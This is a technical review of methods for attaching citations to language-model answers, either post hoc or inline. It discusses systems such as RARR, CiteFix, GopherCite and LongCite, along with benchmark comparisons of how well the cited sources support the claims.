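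Some of RARR's edits introduced errors or contradictions. One draft correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC, and RARR changed this to MeTV after finding a page about reruns. In another case, it corrected Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four per hand but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Overall, its edits improved the accuracy of short answers taken from the factual texts by roughly 5% but slightly lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no questions.

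Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots*, have the model rewrite the whole answer. Their system uses each sentence of the draft to search a copy of Wikipedia split into passages of about 100 words. A judge model labels each sentence factual or nonfactual. If any sentence fails, the system sends the question, the failed sentences and the passages back to the model for a new answer. It repeats this until every sentence passes or it reaches a set number of attempts.

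This method was 69.45% accurate on 2,000 questions that each came with a right answer and a made-up one. The model alone scored 63.4%. Retrieving first lowered that to 61.35%, while asking the model to reason step by step without searching raised it to 68.55%. The test measures whether the system picks the right answer, so it provides no direct evidence about the citations.

The search and the judge both had weaknesses. Li and colleagues had models reword Wikipedia passages as claims and then searched for the originals. The top ten results included the original for 76.8% of the claims reworded by an older GPT-3 model, but only 60.9% of those reworded by GPT-4. In the question test, the judge also had to check whether the sentence contained factual errors, which is different from checking whether the passage supports it. A judge could approve a sentence for being true and so attach a passage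 that never mentions the fact. In a separate check of support verdicts, the best judges agreed with human annotators on 86% of one set of claims and 96% of another. But 90% of the first set and 94% of the second had support, so a judge that approved every claim would have done about as well.

FIDES keeps RARR's revision method but changes how the system splits the draft and searches for evidence. With GPT-3.5-turbo, FIDES averaged 0.676 and RARR 0.485 on an automatic score that combines how much of the answer the evidence supports with how much of the evidence is useful. Revision depends on what the search finds, and most of FIDES's advantage in these tests came from better splitting and searching, before any editing. On one set of questions, the support part of the score was 0.801 before FIDES edited the answers and 0.799 afterwards, while RARR's rose from 0.619 to 0.645.

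### Systems that correct the citations

Sometimes the text is fine but the citation points to the wrong document. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) studied an Amazon system that retrieves documents before writing. For one model, about 80% of the facts that the cited documents didn't support were in another document the system had retrieved.

CiteFix changes an answer's citations but not its wording. It splits the answer at its citation markers, compares each piece with all the retrieved documents, and replaces the citations with the best matches. Because it keeps the number of citations the same, it can't leave a claim uncited, and even a made-up fact gets the closest document. One of its two best methods for scoring matches gives 80% of the weight to words shared with the claim and 20% to the document's relevance to the user's question. A document's relevance score is the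 same for every claim in an answer, so it favors documents that are relevant overall but doesn't help decide which claim they support.

Human auditors checked CiteFix's results on 50 questions. Its best methods improved one model's accuracy by about 15%, on a measure that also required answers to be relevant and complete. Another model scored 21% above the same baseline, so the baseline was at most 41 out of 50 and the 15% gain was about six questions at most. For that stronger model, the keyword method cut the 21% lead to 10.5%, apparently by replacing good citations with worse ones. Qian and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they removed citations and added them again by text similarity, which helped only models that cited badly to begin with.

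Other designs also have problems when the model cannot abstain. In *CiteLab*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used an AI assistant to diagnose a workflow that retrieves documents and writes one sentence at a time. The workflow made the model write a sentence even when the documents were irrelevant, and automatically added a citation to it. Some of these cited sentences were improvised, and others were refusals to answer.

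Newer systems do some of the citation work before or during writing and the rest afterwards. *MedCite* (2025) describes a system for medical answers that retrieves documents before writing and refines the citations in a second pass. In one version of the method in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, the model generates citations itself and software then matches them to the closest real passages. This version identified the right evidence more often than the baseline did, but the passages it chose were less close in meaning to the claims.

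References that don't exist need a different fix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* notes that RARR assumes real evidence for the claim exists and doesn't deal with fabricated web addresses. CiteCheck, a 2026 system described in *Autonomous Research Agents*, uses retrieval to detect corrupted or nonexistent references in scientific text.

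### Checks on finished answers in products

Google added a check of this kind to its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, in September 2023, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Can Now Check Bard's Answers* (2023). A button under a finished answer made Google search for related content and highlight the statements it could evaluate. Google's help text for the feature explained the colors:

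- Green meant that the search had found content that was "likely similar" to the statement. The text warned that the linked page was not necessarily what Gemini had used to write the answer.
- Orange meant that the search had found content that was likely different, or that it had found nothing relevant.
- No highlight meant that there was too little information to evaluate the statement, or that the statement wasn't meant to be factual.

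Google was open about adding the links after the answer was written, but the colors combined outcomes that a careful reader would want to distinguish. An orange statement might be contradicted by a good source or might just be obscure. Green meant only that a source contained similar content, which is weaker than supporting the statement.

It is unclear whether Gemini still has the double-check feature. One version of Google's help index lists a page for viewing related sources and double-checking responses. Another lists only a page for viewing related sources, although the heading above it still includes "Double-check". That page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes a Sources button whose links may include content "related to parts of Gemini's response" and doesn't mention double-checking.

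Google Cloud's grounding service for developers is stricter. The developer submits a finished text and up to 200 passages, and the service returns citations and a support score from 0 to 1. It treats each sentence as one claim and cites a passage only if the supplied evidence supports the whole sentence. For example, a sentence saying that Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet starred in a film gets no citation if only Winslet was in it. The service also marks sentences such as "Here is what I found" as not needing a check. It doesn't correct unsupported sentences, so the developer has to decide what to do with them.

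### Advantages of citing afterwards

A separate citation step works with any model. RARR and Citation-Enhanced Generation work without retraining the model that wrote the draft, and Google Cloud's service can check text written by people. A company can change its writing model and keep the same checker, or use the checker to compare several models.

The second step can also use the whole draft. Saxena and colleagues contrast this with inline citation, where the model chooses each source based on what it has written so far and any evidence it has retrieved. With the full text, a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, detect a contradiction between two paragraphs, or search harder for evidence for the claim on which the conclusion depends. But it has to be designed to do so. RARR had the whole passage about Homer Simpson's fingers and still corrected only one sentence.

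Separating checking from writing makes errors easier to trace. If a citation is wrong, a developer can use the stored passages to see whether the search missed the right page or the judge assessed it incorrectly, and fix only that step. The developer can also limit the search to trusted sources or rerun the check after pages change. The computation required varies widely. CiteFix's keyword matching took about 0.015 seconds per claim, while having a language model choose the document took about 1.6 seconds and gave a smaller improvement. Full revision requires even more computation, because RARR calls a large model to write the questions, compare the draft with each piece of evidence, and make each edit.

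## Retrieving first and writing from the sources

In a retrieve-then-write system, the model writes the answer and its citation markers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the question, the retrieved passages and the answer so far.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, put this into a formula for GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that follows each answer with a quotation:

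P(answer, quote | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(quote | answer, question, c)

Here c is the retrieved text. The model can read c throughout, but it picks the quote after writing the answer, so it has to find a quote that fits. The answer may have come from c or from parametric memory. Menick and colleagues trained the model to make the answer and the quote agree, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the answer was based on the quote.

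### Prompting and training a model to cite

The simplest way to get citation markers is to ask the model for them. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) numbered every sentence of a long document, showed the model one worked example, and told it to follow each statement with the numbers of the sentences that support it. They scored the citations with an F1 that combines recall (how fully the cited sentences support each statement) and precision (the share of citations that are relevant). GPT-4o scored 65.6 out of 100 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.7. The weaker models often got the format wrong, found no evidence for a statement, or cited something irrelevant. GPT-4o tended to cite about six sentences at a time.

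Asking for citations also made many answers worse. GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4, though Claude 3 Sonnet's barely changed. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to measure the correctness of answers as well as their citations.

The alternative is to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of cited answers. Zhang and colleagues made their examples by citing post hoc. A model wrote a question and an answer about a document, and software used each sentence of the answer to find matching chunks of the document. The model then marked which chunks supported which statements and narrowed each citation to particular sentences. The researchers discarded any answer that had citations for fewer than 20% of its statements, because they assumed the model might have relied on memory. They trained two small models on the remaining 44,600 examples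 to write the answer and its citations together.

One of them, LongCite-8B, scored 72.0 for its citations, which were less than half as long as GPT-4o's. It scored 71.7 for correctness, compared with 67.6 for the same model trained on the same answers without citations. When Zhang and colleagues compared answers from a similar pair of models by hand, the one trained with citations made up less and used more of the document, while the other relied mostly on the beginning. They suggest that citation numbers help a model keep track of which parts it has already covered.

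Training on cited answers doesn't always help, though. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, found that a model trained on cited answers gave less correct answers than one trained on the same answers with the citations removed. They think this happens because a marker such as [3] refers to a different document in every prompt, so a model learns only a weak connection between the number and the text it stands for.

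Their method builds each marker's meaning from its document. Yu and colleagues replace the marker's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with the average embedding of the N tokens in document i:

cᵢ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be an ordinary word or a citation. For a citation, the system compares the model's current internal state with the average state for each document and picks a document based on how well they match. On three sets of questions, Llama 3 8B averaged a citation F1 of 53.2 with this method, compared with 32.8 with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and 50.3 with the best earlier method.

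An average of word embeddings represents a document's topic much better than its claims. The average doesn't depend on word order, so it is the same for "Smith sued Jones" and "Jones sued Smith". The model still has the full passages in its prompt, but this mechanism seems better suited to choosing the right document than to checking whether that document supports the sentence.

### Exact quotes and pointers to passages

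While GopherCite was writing a quote, software allowed only tokens that continued a passage in the retrieved document, so every quotation was real. Without that constraint, the trained model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time.

The full system sent the question to Google Search, generated up to 64 candidate answers with quotes, and showed the one that scored highest on a second model, which Menick and colleagues had trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Human raters found the answer plausible and supported by its quote for 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for explanations. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, those figures rose above 90% and 80%, respectively.

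Requiring real quotes helped little without the training. On the questions that asked for explanations, a version that was only prompted, with the same constraint on quotes, gave a plausible and supported answer 21% of the time. Letting the same model answer freely and then picking the source sentences with the most similar wording raised that to 42%. The scoring model also saw only the quote, not the surrounding page, so it could not penalize a quote taken out of context. GopherCite was no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, partly because a quote can accurately report something that is true only in fiction.

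Current systems can cite a source without having the model retype it. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that returns pointers to passages in documents supplied by the developer. When the developer turns citations on, the system splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and Claude can cite one sentence or several in a row. Claude writes each citation in a standard internal format, and software converts this into a location and copies the text found there. The location is a range of characters for plain text and a range of pages for a PDF.

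In one example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The reply that the grass is green includes a citation to characters 0 to 20 and a copy of the first sentence. A developer who wants larger or smaller units can divide the document into blocks, and Claude then cites whole blocks.

Because software copies the text, readers see the source's actual words, but the model still has to choose the right sentence. The feature can't cite images, or the title and background notes that a developer can give the model with each document. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking only for structured data may produce few or no citations, and advises developers who extract data to check that every field has a value and at least one citation.

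### Selecting the evidence first

In the attribute-first method, the model selects passages, groups them by planned sentence and then writes from the groups. Slobodkin and colleagues compared it with a prompt that made the same Gemini model cite whole documents as it wrote. Human judges checked whether each sentence had full support and timed how long checking took:

| Task | Method | Sentences with full support | Time to check |
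|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Cite whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answering questions | Select evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Summarizing several documents | Cite whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summarizing several documents | Select evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |

The time saved is unsurprising because the selected passages in the question task were about 45 times shorter than the whole documents. Summaries had lower support partly because the test was stricter. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the selected passage or an adjacent one. The method highlights the selected passages but leaves the rest of each document in place, so the model can still use details from the surrounding text. Selecting evidence first therefore makes a sentence more likely to have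 come from its cited passage but doesn't guarantee it.

The method also seems to need a capable model. When Yu and colleagues ran it on Llama 3 8B, citation F1 averaged 23.6, compared with 35.3 when they simply gave the model five documents and asked for citations.

### How a wrong citation arises

The search can fail first, by returning documents that support only part of the answer. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asking for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A retrieved document says the treaty was signed in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, but the model has to supply the capital from memory. If it answers Amsterdam and cites that document, the answer is right but the document doesn't fully support it.

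One experiment measured the effect of a failed search by testing several methods on questions that the model could answer from memory. One method was Front, which trains a model to cite only retrieved documents. With Llama 3.1 70B, Front was 77% accurate when a retrieved document contained the answer and 56% when none did. The share of its cited statements that the source supported fell from 73% to 47%. The two groups contained different questions, so some of that drop may come from harder questions, but the model still cited documents when none contained the answer.

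A source's style can make citations less reliable even when the search succeeds. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite documents to read like Reddit posts. Citation recall, here the share of statements backed by the reference they cite, fell from 50% to 29%, and the model refused to answer more often.

Their own method lets the model cite its memory openly. The model writes out a fact from memory as a separate reference, such as "The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam", with a confidence score. When no retrieved document contained the answer, the method raised the 70B model's accuracy to 76%, and citation recall was also 76%, compared with 42% for Front.

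But the label is sometimes wrong. When the documents contained an answer that the model couldn't give from memory, 5% to 15% of its supposed memories included that answer anyway, depending on the model and method. The model had evidently reworded a document and labeled the result as memory.

Another kind of error comes from merging sources. Hirsch and colleagues describe a research agent that wrote that PwC's US firm would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The agent cited a press release that gave the $1 billion. The percentage came from a LinkedIn post and another article, neither of which it cited. Someone who opens the press release will find the $1 billion, the most prominent figure in the sentence, and may well not check the percentage.

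The model can also put the marker on the wrong claim. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the question is why polar bears live in the north and penguins in the south. According to document 1, penguins live in the Southern Hemisphere, where there are no land predators. The model cites document 1 for a claim about polar bears hunting seals on sea ice, and cites document 5 for the claim that penguins live in a predator-free environment. Reassigning markers afterwards, as CiteFix does, can repair this kind of error because the right page is already in the prompt, but it can't supply a page that the search missed.

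### How much text to cite

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, found that making a model cite single sentences, which may be easier to check than longer passages, can make its citations worse. They gave four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, complete documents divided into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Only the block size changed. Because the models always had the whole document, search failures could not affect the results.

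Citing one large block covers more text than citing one sentence, which gives larger blocks an advantage. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues grouped the models' statements by the total number of sentences cited and compared block sizes only within each group. Blocks of four to eight sentences gave the best citation F1 in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and group, and larger blocks were best in the other four. Using the best block size instead of the smallest available raised F1 by between 2% and 97%, with a median gain of 40%, and hardly changed the correctness of the answers.

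They argue that a single sentence often isn't enough evidence. One sentence may name a person while the next explains how that person is related to someone else, so a model that cites only one of them leaves the claim without full support. Very large blocks, however, add irrelevant text.

Short blocks often lowered F1 more for larger models. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, moving to the best block size raised F1 by 2% for Llama 8B, 70% for Llama 70B, 34% for GPT-OSS 20B and 97% for GPT-OSS 120B. Block size can also change how models rank. For these statements, Llama 8B beat both Llama 70B and GPT-OSS 120B with two-sentence blocks but lost to both with four-sentence blocks.

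Some of this may come from the scoring, because precision counts a whole block as relevant if any part of it is. Suppose a passage of eight sentences contains two that together support a claim. Precision is 25% if the model cites the eight sentences separately, but 100% if it cites them as one block. Recall is 100% either way, so F1 rises from 0.4 to 1 even though the reader gets the same text.

Wang and colleagues reply that recall doesn't have this problem, because the judge model assesses all the cited text together, and recall was also usually best below the largest block size. This is good evidence against very large blocks, but it doesn't establish how much of the gain from one-sentence to eight-sentence blocks is real, though recall for the two largest models also peaked at eight sentences in the group citing 16 to 31.

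Grouping statements by the number of sentences they cite may also make the comparison unfair. In the group citing 8 to 15 sentences, a statement written with eight-sentence blocks cites exactly one block, since two would make 16. A statement written with single sentences needs at least eight separate citations to be in the same group, which is unusual and may mean that the claim was harder to support.

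Another of their experiments doesn't rely on the groups, so it avoids this problem. They chose the best block size for each type of task using half of the questions and tested it on the other half. F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences, and the 120B model gained the least. The case against single sentences therefore holds up fairly well, at least by this scoring, but the finding that single sentences hurt larger models more depends on which statements are compared.

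None of this measures how easily people can check the citations. Wang and colleagues labeled 200 statements themselves and report only their impression that they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and had to hunt for the relevant part in citations of 16 or more. Slobodkin and colleagues timed their judges, but they compared short passages with whole documents rather than with paragraphs. Citing a few consecutive sentences seems a sensible default. Zhang and colleagues also got better results when they trained on ranges of neighboring sentences (an F1 of 63.6) than on scattered ones (50.1).

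### Agents that write from notes

In a deep-research system, the model that writes the report may never receive the pages it cites. To find out where errors enter, Hirsch and colleagues test each agent's sentences against only what that agent received, and assume for the moment that its inputs are correct. A judge model takes these steps:

1. Look for text in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If there isn't enough, the sentence is a hallucination.
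2. Set aside any supporting text that has no citation. If the rest no longer supports the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. Check whether the sentence has a citation. If it has none, the agent dropped it.
4. Keep only the supporting text whose citations the sentence also has. If that isn't enough, the sentence has insufficient citations.

Tracing an unsupported sentence in the final report starts with the agent that wrote the report. If that agent's sentence passes, the check moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting text, and continues until a sentence fails or the check reaches a web page. The judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

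They ran this on 20 questions with three leading open-source systems. In each, researcher agents write notes from search results, and an orchestrator is responsible for the final report:

| System | Support in the final report | Researcher's sentences with a mistake | Orchestrator's sentences with a mistake | Final errors traced to the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 70.8% | 30.9% | 84.7% |
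| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 46.6% | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 100% |

Summarizing one page at a time was the most reliable step. MS-Agent's search component made mistakes in 0.9% of the sentences in its single-page summaries. For AI-Q, which summarizes all the pages from a search together, the figure was 62%.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often precise statistics that the cited page didn't contain. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model matters more than the arrangement of agents, because TrajectoryKit used a small 20B model for every role while AI-Q's orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2. They didn't test this by swapping the models.

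AI-Q's researcher made far more mistakes than its orchestrator but accounted for only 15% of the errors in the final reports, partly because many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. The tracing also works backward and stops at the first failure. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error counts as the orchestrator's. The notes behind the 84.7% of errors attributed to the orchestrator may therefore also be faulty.

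Errors that start in the notes can be very hard to spot in the report. In one case, AI-Q's researcher invented commands for scheduling when a Google Cloud computing cluster changes size and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator condensed this into a vaguer statement that the feature existed and kept the citation. Its statement was faithful to the notes. In another case, a search summary added a promise by the US Space Force to share tracking data through joint databases, but the promise appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher and the orchestrator both passed it on with links to real articles.

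Human authors run a similar risk with secondary quotation, which is citing a work that only reports a finding from another source, such as a review article that describes a trial. The author depends on the reviewer having described the trial correctly, much as an orchestrator depends on the notes. Readers of the author's paper can look up the review and see that it is second-hand. But an orchestrator normally cites the original page, so readers have no sign that the writing model saw only notes about it. MS-Agent sometimes cited the notes instead, using internal codes that are no use to readers who can't open the notes.

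The obvious remedy for human authors is to go back to the original source, and Hirsch and colleagues tried something similar in AI-Q by replacing the researcher's notes with excerpts from the pages the notes cited. Over 50 questions, the share of sentences with support rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of relevant citations rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The quality of the reports didn't really change. Keeping the notes but telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised support about as much, to 69.6%. The standard errors on the support figures are three to four percentage points, so gains of five points are promising but far from certain.

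## Experiments that compare the two orders

The early experiments favored retrieving first, and a broader one from 2025 favored citing afterwards. Their results differ partly because almost all of them compared systems that also differed in their models, their searches or how many passages they could cite.

### Early comparisons

In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) gave systems questions that people had typed into Google and asked for a short answer with one supporting Wikipedia paragraph. Five trained raters judged each of 1,000 answers by the "according to" test. The cited paragraph supported 65.5% of answers from the best system that retrieved first, and 55.6% from the best system that answered from memory and then searched. However, the second system matched the expected answer more often (49.5% against 41.1%).

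The system that retrieved first used a 3B-parameter model trained on the full set of example questions. The system that searched afterwards used a 540B model that was given only 64 examples in its prompt. The retrieve-first system also wrote its answer from a single passage and then cited that passage, so the citation was likely to support the answer. The search method mattered more than the order. With BM25, which ranks passages by keyword matches, the best scores were 48.5% for retrieving first and 49.1% for searching afterwards. The gap between the orders appeared with an embedding-based search tuned on the same collection of questions.

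Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark for longer answers. (This is a different Gao from the one behind RARR.) ALCE has 1,000 questions from each of three collections: ambiguous factual questions (ASQA), questions with a list as the answer (QAMPARI), and how and why questions from Reddit (ELI5). Systems cite passages of 100 words, and an entailment model scores the citations in two ways:

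- **Citation recall** is 1 for a statement if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, taken together, entail it. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't entail the statement by itself and the remaining citations still do without it.

If a statement gives the total running time of the three *Lord of the Rings* films and cites a separate page for each film's running time, all three citations count as precise, provided the entailment model can add the times, because the total can't be supported without all three. But a passage that supports half of a statement counts as irrelevant if the other citations already support all of it. The automatic verdicts matched human judgments 85% of the time for recall and 78% for precision.

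ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% on ASQA when it wrote from five retrieved passages, and 26.7% when it answered from memory and a later step added the citations. On ELI5 the figures were 51.1% and 15.5%. The answers from memory were nearly as accurate on ASQA, where they contained 38.3% of the expected short answers compared with 40.4%, and they scored higher on ELI5.

For each statement, the later step cited the most similar of the 100 passages retrieved for the question. It didn't check whether the passage supported the statement, and it left no statement uncited. When Gao and colleagues read the outputs, they found that many answers from memory were correct but didn't resemble any retrieved passage.

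Another of their tests applied the same citing step to text from a small model that was given five passages as input. Citation recall on ASQA was 58.1%, more than double that of ChatGPT's answers from memory, even though the small model's answers were less often correct. The models differ, and the small one had been trained on ASQA, but the result suggests that writing without the sources lowered citation recall more than adding the citations afterward did.

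### The same model in both orders

*An Evaluation Framework for Attributed Information Retrieval using Large Language Models* (Djeddal, Erbacher and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders using the same 3B model and search method. Retrieving first gave a citation recall, which measures support, of 41.6%, compared with 26.7% for searching afterwards. But when the same outputs were scored against the reference citations that came with the questions, searching afterwards did better, with 45.5% of its citations on the list, compared with 36.2% for retrieving first.

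The model also misplaced many of its citation markers. When it was given documents, at least one of them supported about 79% of its sentences, but only 42% had support from a document they cited. A later citation pass could in principle close much of that gap. These support scores are rough, since automatic verdicts on the dataset's own answers had a correlation of only 0.36 with human verdicts.

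Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, came closer to testing the timing of the markers alone. They gave each model a whole document, so it didn't need a search before writing. The model either answered and cited in one step, or answered without citations and left a retriever to find evidence in the same document. The table gives the average evidence score over six tasks for four of the five models:

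| Model | Cites while answering | Retriever cites afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 47.2 |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 68.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3 | 46.2 |
| Longchat 7B | 10.5 | 40.5 |

The quality of the answers hardly changed. Small models guided only by a prompt were bad at citing sources, and a retriever was better at it.

The type of task matters too. More than four-fifths of GPT-4's advantage from citing as it answered came from three tasks in which the answer is a single label, which gives a retriever little text to match. On the only task with long outputs, summarizing government reports, citing afterwards did at least as well for all five models. That task most resembles a cited AI answer. The experiment still changed more than timing, because the model chose the evidence when it cited as it answered, while a retriever chose it when citations were added afterwards.

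### Four datasets and four types of method

Saxena and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. For both inline and post hoc citation, they tested a method without retrieval ("zero-shot"), a fine-tuned model, a method with retrieval, and an "advanced" method. All used Llama 3.1 8B except the fine-tuned post hoc method, CiteBART, which uses an older model, BART.

The advanced inline method, CoT Citation, retrieves evidence and prompts the model to reason step by step. The advanced post hoc method, Li and colleagues' Citation-Enhanced Generation, checks each sentence and rewrites answers that fail the check.

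The datasets were ALCE, LongBench-Cite (questions about long documents), REASONS (sentences from scientific papers that need a citation) and FEVER (short claims to verify). In the results below, "correctness" and "coverage" are the paper's own terms:

| Dataset | Method | Inline coverage | Inline correctness | Post hoc coverage | Post hoc correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | With retrieval | 34% | 32% | 62% | 34% |
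| ALCE | Advanced | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite | With retrieval | 58% | 17% | 78% | 9% |
| LongBench-Cite | Advanced | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS | With retrieval | 80% | 28% | 81% | 27% |
| REASONS | Advanced | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER | With retrieval | 70% | 77% | 75% | 67% |
| FEVER | Advanced | 27% | 94% | 74% | 77% |

(The paper's main text gives the last figure as 75%.)

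Post hoc citation had higher coverage in every row. The correctness results were mixed. Among the plain retrieval methods, which are the closest to a fair comparison, inline citation had higher correctness on three of the four datasets.

Two library experts also rated 100 items for each combination of method and dataset. They found 78% of the post hoc answers correct, compared with 69% of the inline ones. They found "citation hallucination" in 37% of the post hoc answers and 41% of the inline ones.

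Saxena and colleagues conclude that retrieval matters more than the order, and most of their results support this. On FEVER, adding retrieval raised correctness from 27% to 77% for inline citation and from 21% to 67% for post hoc citation. When both used retrieval, the two orders never differed by more than about 10 percentage points in correctness.

The result on ALCE doesn't fit the others. Post hoc citation without retrieval scored 88% for correctness, with perfect precision, and adding retrieval lowered correctness to 34%. Perfect precision would mean that an 8B model citing without a search never named a source outside the reference list, which is hard to believe. Something in how the data was adapted or scored seems a likelier explanation, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

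### What those scores measure

"Correctness" in the table measures agreement with a reference list, as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's citations that are on the list) and recall (the share of the list that the system cites). A citation counts as wrong if the page isn't on the list, even if the page states the claim word for word. The results from Djeddal and colleagues show that one order can do better on this kind of score while the other does better on a test of whether the cited sources support the claims.

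Post hoc citation has its clearest advantage in coverage, but coverage is also the hardest measure to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define it as the proportion of reference citations present in the response, which sounds the same as recall. Yet the advanced post hoc method had a recall of 7% and a coverage of 78% on LongBench-Cite, so the two must measure different things. A chart in the paper labels the measure "entailed coverage", which may mean that the calculation involved an entailment model.

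The human rating called "answer correctness" comes closest to measuring whether the cited sources support the claims, because an answer passed only if its sources backed every claim in it. "Citation hallucination" included real sources outside the reference collection as well as invented ones, so the 37% figure is not the rate of invented sources.

The two ratings are averages over different mixtures of tasks. The fine-tuned inline model ran only on ALCE and LongBench-Cite, and CiteBART ran only on REASONS. The nine-point gap in answer correctness could be partly due to the datasets each group was tested on.

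The advanced methods also differ in much more than timing. Citation-Enhanced Generation checks its sentences against the evidence, and checking has a large effect by itself. Removing the entailment check from *VeriCite* (2025), a system that retrieves first, left its answers about as correct but severely reduced citation quality. On ALCE, post hoc citation led by 21 points in correctness with the advanced methods but by only two with plain retrieval, so the extra components probably explain most of the larger gap.

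Saxena and colleagues also had to adapt each dataset to the order it wasn't built for. In REASONS, the inline method received a list of candidate titles and rewrote the target sentence with a citation. In FEVER, the inline method generated both the statement and its citation, while the post hoc method received a fixed statement and only had to find a source. A model that writes its own statement can fit it to the evidence or drift from the claim it was supposed to verify. Either would change the score for reasons unrelated to when the citation is added.

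The choice of an 8B model may also have helped post hoc citation, since the small prompted models that Buchmann and colleagues tested were the ones that benefited from it. None of the scores measure causal faithfulness, so a post hoc method could get the best score in every row of the table with sources that had no part in producing the answers.

### Post hoc citation in high-stakes use

Saxena and colleagues recommend retrieval-based post hoc citation for high-stakes applications, and inline citation where precision is critical, such as strict claim verification. They argue that people making important decisions need sources for as much of the answer as possible. This is reasonable for a research summary that someone will check, but high-stakes work often needs precision too. For example, a doctor checking a dose is probably better off with no citation than with a wrong one.

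Citations can also make a bad draft look sound. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* warns that errors in the draft can persist if the later check misses them. Even a perfect check of whether sources support the claims would let through a false claim that a source repeats, or a true statement that doesn't answer the question.

*MedCite* provides numbers for this problem. It compares three designs on biomedical questions, with sources from PubMed, a database of medical research. The third is its own multi-pass design, in which the model retrieves documents and writes an answer with citations. The system then searches again for each statement and combines the old and new citations, using a language model to choose among the new documents. These are the results with GPT-4o:

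| Design | BioASQ: right answers | BioASQ: citation recall | PubMedQA: right answers | PubMedQA: citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory, cite afterwards | 87.7% | 79.6% | 50.6% | 75.9% |
| Retrieve, cite while writing | 92.6% | 53.9% | 75.6% | 51.3% |
| Retrieve, cite while writing, search again | 92.6% | 84.9% | 75.6% | 84.5% |

On PubMedQA, the model that answered from memory was right only half the time, but about three-quarters of its statements had full support. Someone judging the first two designs by their citations would choose the one that gives more wrong answers. This is strong evidence against adding citations to medical answers written from memory, but not against late citation in general, since the third design also searches after writing and is as accurate as the second. Retrieval doesn't always improve accuracy, either. UltraMedical, a smaller medical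 model, was right less often on BioASQ when it retrieved and cited as it wrote (63.4%) than when it answered from memory (68.1%), apparently because it handled the longer prompts poorly.

These results seem to contradict ALCE, where adding citations to answers written from memory gave very low recall. But the citing steps were quite different. ALCE's step picked one passage from those already retrieved for the question, while the medical system searched 24.6 million documents for each statement and could cite several of them.

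Another experiment in *MedCite* kept the answers fixed and changed only how the system found sources for them. When Llama 3 8B chose from the documents retrieved before writing, citation recall was 54.7% and precision was 41.4%. When the system ran a new search for each statement and the model chose from those results, recall rose to 65.8% and precision to 61.0%. The new citations supported the answers better but were less causally faithful, because the newly found documents played no part in producing the answers.

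### Comparisons from 2026

Newer experiments control more conditions, but they still don't isolate timing. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* used the same Gemma model to write answers with inline citations and answers that were matched to documents afterwards. On ASQA, matching afterwards scored 94 for agreement with the reference documents, compared with 18 for prompted inline citation. But each question came with fewer than two documents on average, so almost any citation would have agreed.

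Inline citation scored higher on similarity between claim and evidence (64 against 43). According to the paper, similarity is likely to be inflated when a model writes a claim and its quotation together. Neither score measures whether the evidence supports the claim.

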